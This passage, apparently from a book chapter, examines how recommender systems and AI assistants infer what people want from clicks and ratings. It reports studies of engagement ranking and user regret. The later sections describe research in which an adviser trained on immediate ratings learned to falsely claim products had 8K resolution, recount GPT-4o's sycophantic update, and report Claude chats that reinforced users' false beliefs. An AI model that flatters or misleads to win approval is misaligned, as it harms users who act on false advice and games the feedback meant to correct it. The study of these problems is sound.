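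The plan to stop at ten conflicts with the later choice to watch another clip, just as Sunday's choice conflicted with Monday's. Bernheim and Rangel's method can't show that the plan is better for the viewer than the extra clip. But a system can consider which choice the viewer meant it to act on, and this favors the plan. The viewer set the limit for evenings like this one, whereas someone who taps on a clip may not be thinking about the limit. If the viewer instead says, "I know I said ten, but give me another half hour", that is a new instruction about the plan itself, and it should normally replace the old one. The exception is a plan that people make because they expect to want to break it. Someone who blocks gambling sites for a month expects to want them unblocked, so the block would be pointless if the system unblocked them as soon as they asked.

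The number of clicks on one side doesn't change this. After a month, the log might contain thousands of late-night taps and a single Sunday plan. Bernheim and Rangel give two reasons to doubt the proposal to go by whatever a person chooses most often. First, there is no natural way to count situations, since anyone can divide them more finely. Second, a rare situation may be the one in which a person decides best. If an app offers its users a hundred chances a night to continue and one chance a month to set a limit, its design largely determines the count.

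Instructions have limits too, because people can give them by mistake. If Norma tells an assistant to buy the yellow box "for the bananas", the assistant should tell her that the yellow box contains pears and let her choose again, rather than buy it without comment or quietly buy the red one. That corrects her error without overruling her. Similarly, an app that detects its user still tapping at a quarter past ten can mention the limit and ask whether it still applies.

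## What happens when recommender systems track choices?

When a recommender system ranks items by how people are likely to respond, people use it more, but the extra use is weak evidence that they benefit. Twitter's users looked at far more posts when software chose the order than when the newest came first. Yet when researchers asked about individual posts, users said they wanted the software's choices only slightly more than the newest posts, and they wanted its political choices less.

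### How a click becomes a ranking

A social media feed starts from a pool of candidates, such as recent posts from the accounts a person follows. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the person is to click on each candidate, like it, reply to it or linger over it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight the company chose, adds up the results and puts the highest-scoring candidate at the top. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. They describe such a weighted sum as the typical core of a ranking algorithm, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

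The weights given to predicted actions can affect a feed's ranking as much as the predictions themselves. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). The table applies that ratio to two posts with invented probabilities.

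| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 0.2% | 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154 |
| A provocative political post | 4% | 1% | 0.04 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.31 |

This user is more than twice as likely to like the photo as the political post. The political post still ranks first because the user is more likely to reply to it, perhaps to disagree.

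A recommender system that tracks choices relies on revealed preference. It counts whatever a person responds to as what they want, so its score estimates decision utility. Companies often judge changes to the ranking by similar measures. They typically test a new feature for a week or two, comparing the clicks and views of people who have it with those of people who don't.

People use platforms more when feeds are ranked by predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and that these users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than users with ranked feeds. In experiments in 2020, a mostly chronological feed cut people's time on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10% over three months. If choices were always good evidence of what benefits people, these figures would be a strong argument for ranked feeds.

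### Refilling the bowl

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may kindly refill the bowl when the guest hopes someone will take it away. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so anything that goes wrong comes from how it interprets their behaviour rather than from greed for advertising money.

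In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive part and a reflective part, and goes through a stream of items one at a time. After each item, the impulsive part moves on to the next with probability p, whatever the reflective part would prefer. The researchers call p the *moreishness* of the content. If the impulsive part does nothing, the reflective part decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also takes up time worth W, the value of whatever the person would otherwise be doing.

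The reflective part wants one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The sum 1 + q + q² + … equals 1/(1 − q). Once the reflective part has had enough, the impulsive part carries on for at least one more item with probability p, for at least two with probability p², and so on, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. So:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

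The person gains v − W from each item they wanted. They lose W on each extra item, which takes up their time and gives the reflective part nothing. So:

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective part also decides whether to open the app. If the net value of a visit is negative, the user doesn't open it and the session length is zero.

Suppose q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1. The person then wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each.

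| Moreishness (p) | Extra items | Session length | Net value of a visit | Does the user visit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.833 (5/6) | 5 | 15 | 0 | Only just |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19, if they came | −4 | No |

A company that saw only session lengths would think it was improving as p rose from 0 to 0.8, even though the value of a visit fell from 5 to 1. As p rose further, sessions would peak at 15 items, where a visit is worth nothing, and then the user would abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that if only moreishness varies, the content that maximises session length leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero.

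Session length alone can't reveal the problem in time, because sessions would also average 14 items if p were zero and the content were interesting enough to keep the reflective part engaged for that long. A visit would then be worth 14 × 0.5 = 7, seven times as much as the 14-item visit in the table.

Moreish content can benefit users in this model, because content that is hard to put down may also be better. If v = 1.5 + p, the value of a visit climbs from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of about 9.7 at p = 0.68, and falls to zero only at p = 0.93, where sessions average 24 items. A company that maximised session length would raise p far beyond that peak, but the first increases would help users. Longer sessions can also leave the user worse off without any impulsiveness, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. With p at zero, twenty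 videos worth 1.2 each have a net value of 4, while ten worth 1.5 each have a net value of 5.

People may quit less readily than the model predicts. The user stays away at p = 0.9 because they correctly estimate what an average visit is worth. But duration neglect could distort that estimate, because the losses in the table come entirely from extra length. Someone who remembers only that the clips were fairly good might keep opening the app and lose 4 units each time. The company would then see longer and longer sessions and no collapse.

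Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective part's values are the person's real ones. This assumption is open to the same doubts as the "inner rational agent". Also, p covers anything that keeps a person going automatically, from autoplay to wanting without liking, so a high p doesn't identify the cause.

### Do people want what the ranking gives them?

If people's use of social media showed how much good it did them, those who stopped should become less happy. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments from 2016 and 2022 in which people induced to stop did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. The model would predict this if many visits had a net value near zero. The experiments are only rough evidence about ranking, though, because people who leave a platform lose their friends' messages as well as the algorithm's selections. A measure of happiness may also miss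 some of their reasons for using the platform.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested Twitter's engagement-based ranking by asking people about the tweets it chose. They recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

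The table shows, in standard deviations, how the two sets of tweets differ. A positive number means the figure was higher for the tweets the ranking selected.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| The user wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, users preferred the ranked tweets, but only by 0.06, which is very small for a system that gets people to look at so many more posts. For political tweets, the ranking did worse than no ranking. The effects on readers' feelings were also mixed, since the ranked tweets made them angrier, sadder and more anxious but also a little happier (0.12). The political ones also left them thinking worse of the other side.

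Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what the person had said they wanted. The new top ten contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it included fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed that followed people's stated wishes might therefore be more pleasant and more one-sided. However, twenty tweets is a very small pool, and the engagement-based ranking had supplied half of it. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

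Epstein and colleagues found a related gap on X, formerly Twitter, in late 2024. They compared the basic values 715 Americans reported, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values reasonably well (an average correlation of .30). But the values that made the algorithm more likely to promote one of these posts had a slight negative correlation with the users' own (−.15). The mismatch was much greater for Democrats (−.23) than for Republicans (−.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

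Replies may be part of the explanation. People generally liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and those that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. If a system gives a reply 27 times the weight of a like, a person who argues with posts they dislike will be shown more of them. Epstein and colleagues suggest this as a possible mechanism but have not tested it causally. Their data on individual responses came from only 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of those responses.

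### Sessions people regret

A person's judgment of a single post can't show whether they think the whole session was a mistake. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people about entire sessions of social media use over seven days. When participants closed one of the apps, they were prompted on their phone to rate their regret from 1 to 7 and say whether they had spent more or less time than they had intended. The researchers analysed 1,445 sessions, half of them on Instagram. The median session lasted 1.4 minutes, and the longest lasted two and a half hours.

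About 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions of the same person. This suggests that regret depends more on the occasion than on the kind of user, and that a system can't avoid it just by identifying people who tend to overuse their phones. But the participants were mostly undergraduates, and the researchers selected them for using social media heavily. People in a more varied group would probably differ more from one another.

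Regret was about twice as strongly related to staying longer than intended as to session length (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). When both were included in the same analysis, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18 and the one for overstaying hardly changed. People answered both questions after the session, so someone who already regretted it may have been more likely to say they had stayed too long. The weak role of length is easier to believe, because a much larger earlier study that Ahmed and colleagues cite, of 86,402 sessions of app use, found that duration did not predict how meaningful or problematic a session felt. Whether people had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit did predict this.

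Regret was also higher between midnight and ten in the morning, even after the researchers allowed for longer sessions at night. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, W is larger when the alternative is sleep, so a viewer gives up more to watch the same clip. Our viewer's 150 minutes of videos might have been fine on a rainy Sunday afternoon, but a system that records only how long people watch would record both the same way.

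It doesn't follow that a system should simply minimise regret. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) describes a fictional meeting at a technology company, where a researcher proposes minimising the regret that users feel when they carefully review what they did. The company's ethicist objects that someone who regrets one choice might have regretted the alternative even more. People can also have no regrets about a session that wasn't worth much to them. In Ahmed and colleagues' data, people's ratings of regret and of meaningfulness were only weakly related (−.18).

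### What platforms say they optimise

Platforms have known for years that engagement can be misleading. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it. By early 2024, several companies had said publicly that they rank content partly by predicted survey answers. YouTube said in 2021 that it had trained a model to predict how all its viewers would answer a satisfaction survey. Facebook said it predicted whether people would find a post worth their time, and Instagram said it predicted whether they would find a video entertaining or funny.

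Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can "maximise" something in four ways: as a goal for the whole company, a target for a team over six to twelve months, a test that new features must pass, or a term in the ranking formula. A company could truthfully say that it optimises for satisfaction even if survey predictions had a small weight in the formula and every new feature still had to increase viewing. Milli and colleagues (2025) conclude that engagement remains the dominant factor in ranking, partly because survey answers are much scarcer than clicks.

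Because few users see a survey, a company has to predict everyone else's answers. At one platform in the workshop, predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they explained only about 4% of the variation. The models also use engagement data, so they may reproduce some of the errors the survey was supposed to correct. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" also sets such a low standard that most people give it four or five out of five. YouTube has used a scale on which three of the five options were "very good" or better.

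Surveys can still improve what people see. When Facebook ranked political content partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Improving people's lives in general is harder. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Ranking may matter little to most people's well-being, or it may have a large effect on a small group that barely changes the average.

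The type of utility a survey measures depends on when users are asked. Asking right after a video gives an immediate rating. Some platforms ask about the last session when the user next opens the app, which measures remembered utility. Users will probably neglect the session's duration when they answer, as people do when they rate other memories, unless the question mentions time.

### Waiting to see who comes back

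Another remedy is to give less weight to what people do during a visit and more to whether they return. These measures can conflict. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and exceeded that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed several ranking penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. A company that relied on two-week tests would have made the wrong decision in both cases, even by its own commercial standards.

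Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose a way to infer value from the timing of return visits. In their model, which they developed at Meta, every visit makes another more likely through two kinds of pull. Moreish content exerts a pull that fades quickly, and useful content one that fades slowly. The expected rate of visits at any moment is

μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

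where μ is the person's basic rate, s is the time since a past visit, and the sum covers all past visits. Each α is the number of further visits that a pull produces on average, and each β is how fast it fades, with β₁ larger than β₂.

Suppose each pull eventually produces half a visit on average (α = 0.5), and that the moreish pull decays at a rate of β₁ = 2 per day and the useful pull at β₂ = 0.1. A day after a visit, the moreish pull adds 0.135 to the daily rate of visits and the useful pull adds 0.045. After five days, the moreish pull adds almost nothing, while the useful pull still adds 0.030. Late returns are therefore mostly due to useful content, so a platform could favour the kinds of content that tend to precede them.

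Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data will separate the two pulls, but they tested the method only on artificial data. Their model also leaves out long-term addiction, in which people may keep returning whatever their visits are like. A person who opens an app every night out of habit could therefore look like a satisfied customer.

A return visit is still a choice, so this remedy measures decision utility over a longer period. It probably also reflects remembered utility, since people decide whether to come back partly from memory, as the spring-break study suggested. Return visits may therefore not reflect losses that people have forgotten, or how long an experience lasted if people overlooked that when remembering it.

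### Separating temptation from value

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) describes how one of the researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* as their first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. They eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight. The story shows why it isn't enough to recommend whatever would benefit people most, because they also have to choose it over everything else they could be doing.

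In Anwar and colleagues' model, each option has an *enrichment*, its real value to the user, and a *temptation*, its immediate appeal. People choose by a weighted average of the two. Suppose enrichment gets a quarter of the weight and the only alternative to the app is online gambling. The scores for enrichment and temptation are invented.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
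| Serious documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Gambling, outside the app | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |

If the app recommends only the documentary, the user gambles instead and gains nothing. The science show is tempting enough to beat gambling, so recommending it gives the user an enrichment of 6. Adding the cat videos would reduce this to 2, because the user would pick them. A longer list can therefore do harm, which would be impossible if people always chose what was best for them. If the alternative were revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 9 and a temptation of 3, its choice score would be 4.5. The app should then recommend the documentary or nothing, so that the user revises.

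To estimate enrichment, Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. If enrichment gets three-quarters of the weight in ratings, the cat videos get a rating of 3.75. Someone who knew the weights could recover the enrichment from the rating and the choice score: (3 × 3.75 − 7.25)/2 = 2. But nobody can observe the weights, so they have to be estimated along with everything else.

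The method beat ranking by clicks and ranking by ratings in every simulation that Anwar and colleagues report. One simulation used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but the data didn't include clicks, so the researchers simulated them. They assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, and they tested the method on choices generated by the fitted model. The results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, which has yet to be tested on a real platform.

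The method also doesn't settle which utility to track. Enrichment can stand for stated preferences, long-term benefits or anything else that users really want to maximise. In practice, enrichment will be whatever the ratings reflect, so a company that asks "Did you enjoy it?" will estimate something different from one that asks "Are you glad you watched it?"

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, define benefit more narrowly, as the experienced value of an outing minus the travel cost. They consider two rules for when an app should withhold a recommendation. The first allows a recommendation only if the outing is likely enough to be worth the journey, and the second only if the user can expect to do nearly as well as with their best alternative. An excellent restaurant across town might fail both tests on a night of heavy traffic.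 They call the shortfall from the best alternative "regret", but it is a calculated difference that the user may never feel. They use a simulated population because nobody can observe what the same person would have experienced without the recommendation.

### How much work is it to steer a feed?

The remaining option is to let users decide. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of their users adjust any ranking control other than following accounts. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Because the default affected both figures, neither is a clean measure of what people want.

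The few people who do use controls provide useful information. When Facebook made more use of the small "X" for dismissing posts, the share of posts that users said were worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. Like a click, a dismissal records a choice, but the person makes it to change what they see.

Other tools interrupt people instead of asking for instructions. Ahmed and colleagues describe a field experiment with 280 people in which an app called One Sec added a short wait and a chance to cancel whenever someone opened a distracting app. This cut how often they opened such apps by 57% over six weeks. The drop reflects what people choose when they have a moment to think, but it doesn't establish that they enjoyed their evenings more.

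Kleinberg and colleagues' formulas suggest that a pause during a session would help someone who is stuck but make the visit worse for someone who isn't. Suppose every tenth item is a break that takes as long as a normal item, has no value of its own, and always gives the reflective part a chance to leave. With the earlier numbers, the break raises the net value of a visit from 1 to about 1.3 when p is 0.8, but lowers it from 4 to about 3.1 when p is 0.5.

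People can also try to train a feed by ignoring what they don't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead they would have to plan. In one of his examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose they listen to ten songs whenever they start on the singer and four whenever they start on calm music. A system that maximises listening will offer the singer unless the person accepts less than 40% of the time, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. Each time they refuse, they give up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

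Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon, which is how far ahead they must look to align the system with their own interests instead of ending up serving the system's. The horizon can be long, particularly because the system starts from what other users like. It becomes much shorter if users can send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click on a button that does nothing else, because they can then show that they want something different without giving up the music. Shirali's system responds optimally to every signal, but on a real platform, a "not interested" button would help only if the company gave it more weight than the ten songs.

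## What do AI assistants learn from their users' ratings?

AI assistants learn from ratings to give answers that people approve of at the moment they rate them. These answers are usually helpful. But people often rate advice before trying it, so an assistant can also earn approval by flattering them or making them expect too much. People can rate the same advice very differently once they know how it turned out.

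### From ratings to behaviour

Developers begin with a language model that has learned to continue text of every kind. To turn it into an assistant, they train it on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such comparisons, the developer trains a separate *preference model*, which gives every answer a score. In a common version, the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B is

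1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. The assistant then writes answers to new requests, the preference model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, note that developers now also train on other material, including examples generated from written principles, but that human feedback still plays a central role.

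The preference model can learn only from what influenced people's ratings. If people couldn't tell that a confident answer was wrong, the model will learn to score confident wrong answers highly. What it learns therefore depends on what people know when they give a rating. Suppose someone who has quarrelled with their sister asks an assistant to draft a message to her.

| Signal | What the user has to go on | After the quarrel |
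|---|---|---|
| A choice between two answers | How the two answers read | They pick the sharper of two drafts |
| A thumb up or down at the end of the chat | The whole conversation, and a guess about what will follow | Thumb up, because the draft puts their anger so well |
| A verdict some days later | What followed, as far as they know, and their memory of the chat | They wish they had never sent it |

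A user's choice between two drafts is evidence of decision utility, but only in a narrow sense, because the user is choosing between pieces of text without knowing what either will lead to. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down combines a judgement of the conversation with predicted utility. A verdict given later is closest to remembered utility, but it also reflects events after the conversation ended.

### When a rating is a forecast

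Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that an immediate rating of advice is largely a forecast. Advice helps or harms people later, through what they do with it, so someone who rates it straight away has to guess its effect, and the assistant has just influenced that guess.

They study this with a shopping adviser. A shopper who buys nothing gets a benefit of 0, and one who buys a product that lacks a required feature gets −1. If the product has the feature, the benefit is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the benefit is 1 for the cheapest suitable product and 0.5 for one that costs twice as much.

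Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, but none on sale has it. If the adviser recommends one anyway, and the shopper is 90% sure that it is suitable and the cheapest, the shopper expects a benefit of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

| The adviser's answer | Benefit the shopper expects | Benefit the shopper gets |
|---|---|---|
| None of these has 8K | 0, since they buy nothing | 0 |
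| This one has 8K | 0.8 | −1 |

A shopper who rates the adviser by expected benefit will prefer the false answer. Even a careful shopper will do so, because they can't see the specifications and can ask only the adviser.

Liang and colleagues call the expected benefit the *foresight value*. It is an average over what the user believes after the conversation, so an assistant can raise it by changing those beliefs. Their *hindsight value* is an average over outcomes that the assistant's answer affected only through what the user did next. If people rate the assistant after seeing an outcome, it can no longer gain by persuading them that the television has 8K.

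Users can rate some responses without predicting how much they will benefit. Someone who asks for a joke has already had the benefit by the time they rate it, so an immediate thumbs-up or thumbs-down is probably the best evidence available. Prediction is most of a problem when users rate advice about money, health, work and other people, because nearly all the benefit comes later.

### A shopping adviser that learned to mislead

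Liang and colleagues built a simulated shop with ten kinds of product to see what training on forecasts does. In each conversation, the adviser could see the prices and eight features of three products, and the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shopper, decided whether to buy and compared pairs of conversations. The researchers collected 11,000 comparisons and used them to train small open models as advisers.

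When simulated shoppers gave their ratings before learning how their purchases had turned out, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true benefit fell. True benefit ended below zero, so on average the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained adviser said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the shoppers learned whether a purchase met their requirement before rating it, satisfaction and true benefit rose together. Training on immediate ratings had a similar effect in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

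The researchers then tested two trained advisers on 200 people, each of whom needed a product that met a requirement, such as 8K resolution. Half used the adviser trained on immediate ratings, and half used the one trained on ratings given after an outcome. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the adviser from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

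| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these advisers by their immediate ratings would have no reason to prefer either, although one led to regret almost three times as often. People who gave higher immediate ratings to the adviser trained on outcomes also tended to benefit more, but the other adviser's ratings had no detectable relationship to benefit. This suggests that immediate ratings are informative when an assistant is honest and become less so as training rewards it for pleasing people.

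The experiment shows the effect clearly, but in a simple case. Nobody spent their own money or took a television home, and the researchers decided in advance what counted as a benefit. People who bought nothing received no further information, so an adviser would not have been penalized for talking them out of a good purchase. The finding that people regretted buying the wrong product is convincing, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real shop.

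Real outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, so Liang and colleagues propose simulating them. After the assistant gives its advice, another model predicts what the user would do and what would follow, and the person or model giving the rating sees the result. They argue that this is safe from manipulation even if the simulation contains mistakes, because the assistant's answer doesn't affect those mistakes. That seems right, but an assistant can't learn to avoid a harm that the simulation leaves out, and how a sister will take a message is much harder to simulate than whether a television has 8K resolution.

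### How ChatGPT came to flatter its users

An assistant is *sycophantic* if it puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

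OpenAI trains its models on several signals at once, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the update combined these changes, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, but OpenAI thinks user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem.

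The tests before the release failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like it. It later said this was "the wrong call". If training has taught a model to win approval, a test that measures approval is a poor way to find out whether it has learned anything else. The testers' unease was better evidence because it didn't come from user ratings or usage.

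In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help more if users eventually recognize flattery than if they go on believing it.

### Approval for conversations that may do harm

Sharma and three colleagues, two of the four at Anthropic, looked for this problem in real conversations with Claude. They used an automated system to find chats that could disempower people by leading them to false beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions and actions that ought to express their own values. For example, some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages and appeared to send them word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

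The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumb up or down. Chats with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs up than average. One reason may be that people got what they asked for. False beliefs usually came from the assistant agreeing with ideas users had brought to it, and rarely from outright invention. Many users actively sought that agreement.

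A chat with the potential to disempower someone may not have harmed them. A person who asks for a finished message may simply be bad at writing messages, and the researchers allow that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide. The few chats with signs that something had actually gone wrong are more revealing. Where people seemed to have acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, approval was far below average. Some had sent a message that the assistant drafted and then come back to say "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me". The ratings are low partly because the researchers used expressions of regret, among other signs, to identify these cases. But they still show that people will mark an assistant down once they hold it responsible for a bad outcome.

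People who had adopted false beliefs still gave the assistant above-average ratings. The researchers describe about 50 cases in which users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies or other distorted versions of reality. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or lost money as a result, but most went on believing. One typical comment was "you've opened my eyes". Such a person would think the assistant had given them important information that nobody else would, so a high rating would make sense to them.

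We can't learn from the ratings how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, because nobody showed them one. Users who give a thumbs up or down may also differ from those who don't. The researchers could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so someone who closed the chat, sent the message and regretted it the next morning would appear satisfied in the data.

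Training on preferences also doesn't necessarily pass these ratings straight on to the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 invented requests designed to lead an assistant to take over. Claude wrote 32 answers to each request. The answers that the preference model ranked highest were no less disempowering than the rest, and at most slightly more. The model therefore didn't show the users' apparent preference for disempowering answers, but it did little to discourage them.

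### Asking again two days later

An obvious remedy is to ask people again once they have had time to use an answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension to do this. After a conversation about one of nine practical topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, it prompted the user to rate the assistant's response. If the user later opened an email that shared many words with the conversation, such as a booking confirmation, the extension showed them the conversation again and prompted them for new ratings.

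Eight people used it for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received both sets of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. More than two-thirds of the recorded conversations were about homework.

| Rating (1 to 5) | Times raised | Times lowered | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
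| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

On every measure, people who changed their minds mostly became more critical. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = .045), which is weak evidence because the researchers tested five measures. If those tests were independent and nothing had really changed, there would be about a 23% chance of at least one result below .05. The 71 pairs also came from only eight people. If the first ratings were near the top of the scale, which is common, they had more room to fall than to rise.

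The participants' explanations are more informative than the averages. An estate agent asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy and passed the answer on to her colleagues with complete confidence. She lowered her rating after one of them told her that the policy had been repealed. Another participant followed a recipe that had looked fine, but she needed YouTube to understand part of it and ended up with less food than she expected. She had not rated that conversation through the extension. Checking also led one participant to raise his ratings for relevance and accuracy, after he discussed a school project with an assistant and then read several papers.

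But some of the changes came from the study itself rather than from new evidence about the answer. One participant said the repeated questions had made her notice how readily the assistant affirmed whatever she said, so she became more critical of it in general. Her judgement may well have improved, but an ordinary user who isn't asked such questions might never make the same correction.

### Knowledge or hindsight?

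A later rating differs from an immediate one in two ways, because the person may know more about the consequences and has more to remember. The studies by Liang and Gebreegziabher help to separate these. Liang's participants learned the outcome during the same session, with little time to forget anything, and their ratings of the misleading adviser still fell by more than a point. So learning the outcome can change a rating on its own. Gebreegziabher's participants waited nearly two days but did not always learn anything about the consequences. The extension reacted to a related email, which doesn't prove that the user had acted on the advice or found out whether it was good.

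Waiting is therefore useful mainly because it lets people find things out, and how long to wait should depend on the advice. A few minutes may be enough for code that either runs or fails, while a recipe needs an evening and the message to the sister perhaps a week. Advice on choosing a career might take years to judge, and by then the person would struggle to remember what the assistant had said or to separate its effect from everything else.

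Memory can distort ratings given later. Someone who spent forty minutes getting an answer that should have taken five may remember the answer and forget the wait, since people give little weight to duration when they look back. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think we could have seen an outcome coming once we know it, can also distort ratings. Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel with excellent reviews and a fire alarm keeps the guest awake. The guest may blame the recommendation, although it was a good one on the evidence available. Such bad luck will mostly average out across thousands of guests, but a general tendency to find past advice obviously foolish will not. Gebreegziabher and colleagues accept that they can't tell how far their participants' revisions reflected better judgement, changed expectations or hindsight bias.

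Some of this is avoidable. Showing people the original conversation, as the extension did, means they don't have to remember what the assistant said. Asking about particular facts also helps, because "Did the hotel match the description?" is harder to answer from a vague impression than "How good was the advice?"

Asking later or asking a better question won't correct a rating if the person is still deceived. The estate agent found out that the policy had been repealed because a colleague happened to know. If nobody had told her, her second rating would have been as high as the first, and training on it would have rewarded the same mistake again. Liang's method avoids this only because the researchers, who knew the facts, told every buyer whether the product was suitable. The people who had adopted conspiracy theories with Claude's help had nobody they trusted to tell them the facts. They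 might give even more favourable ratings after two days or two months, because they would have had longer to find confirmation. To correct such ratings, a developer needs evidence about the facts from a source other than the user.

### Four weeks with a friendlier assistant

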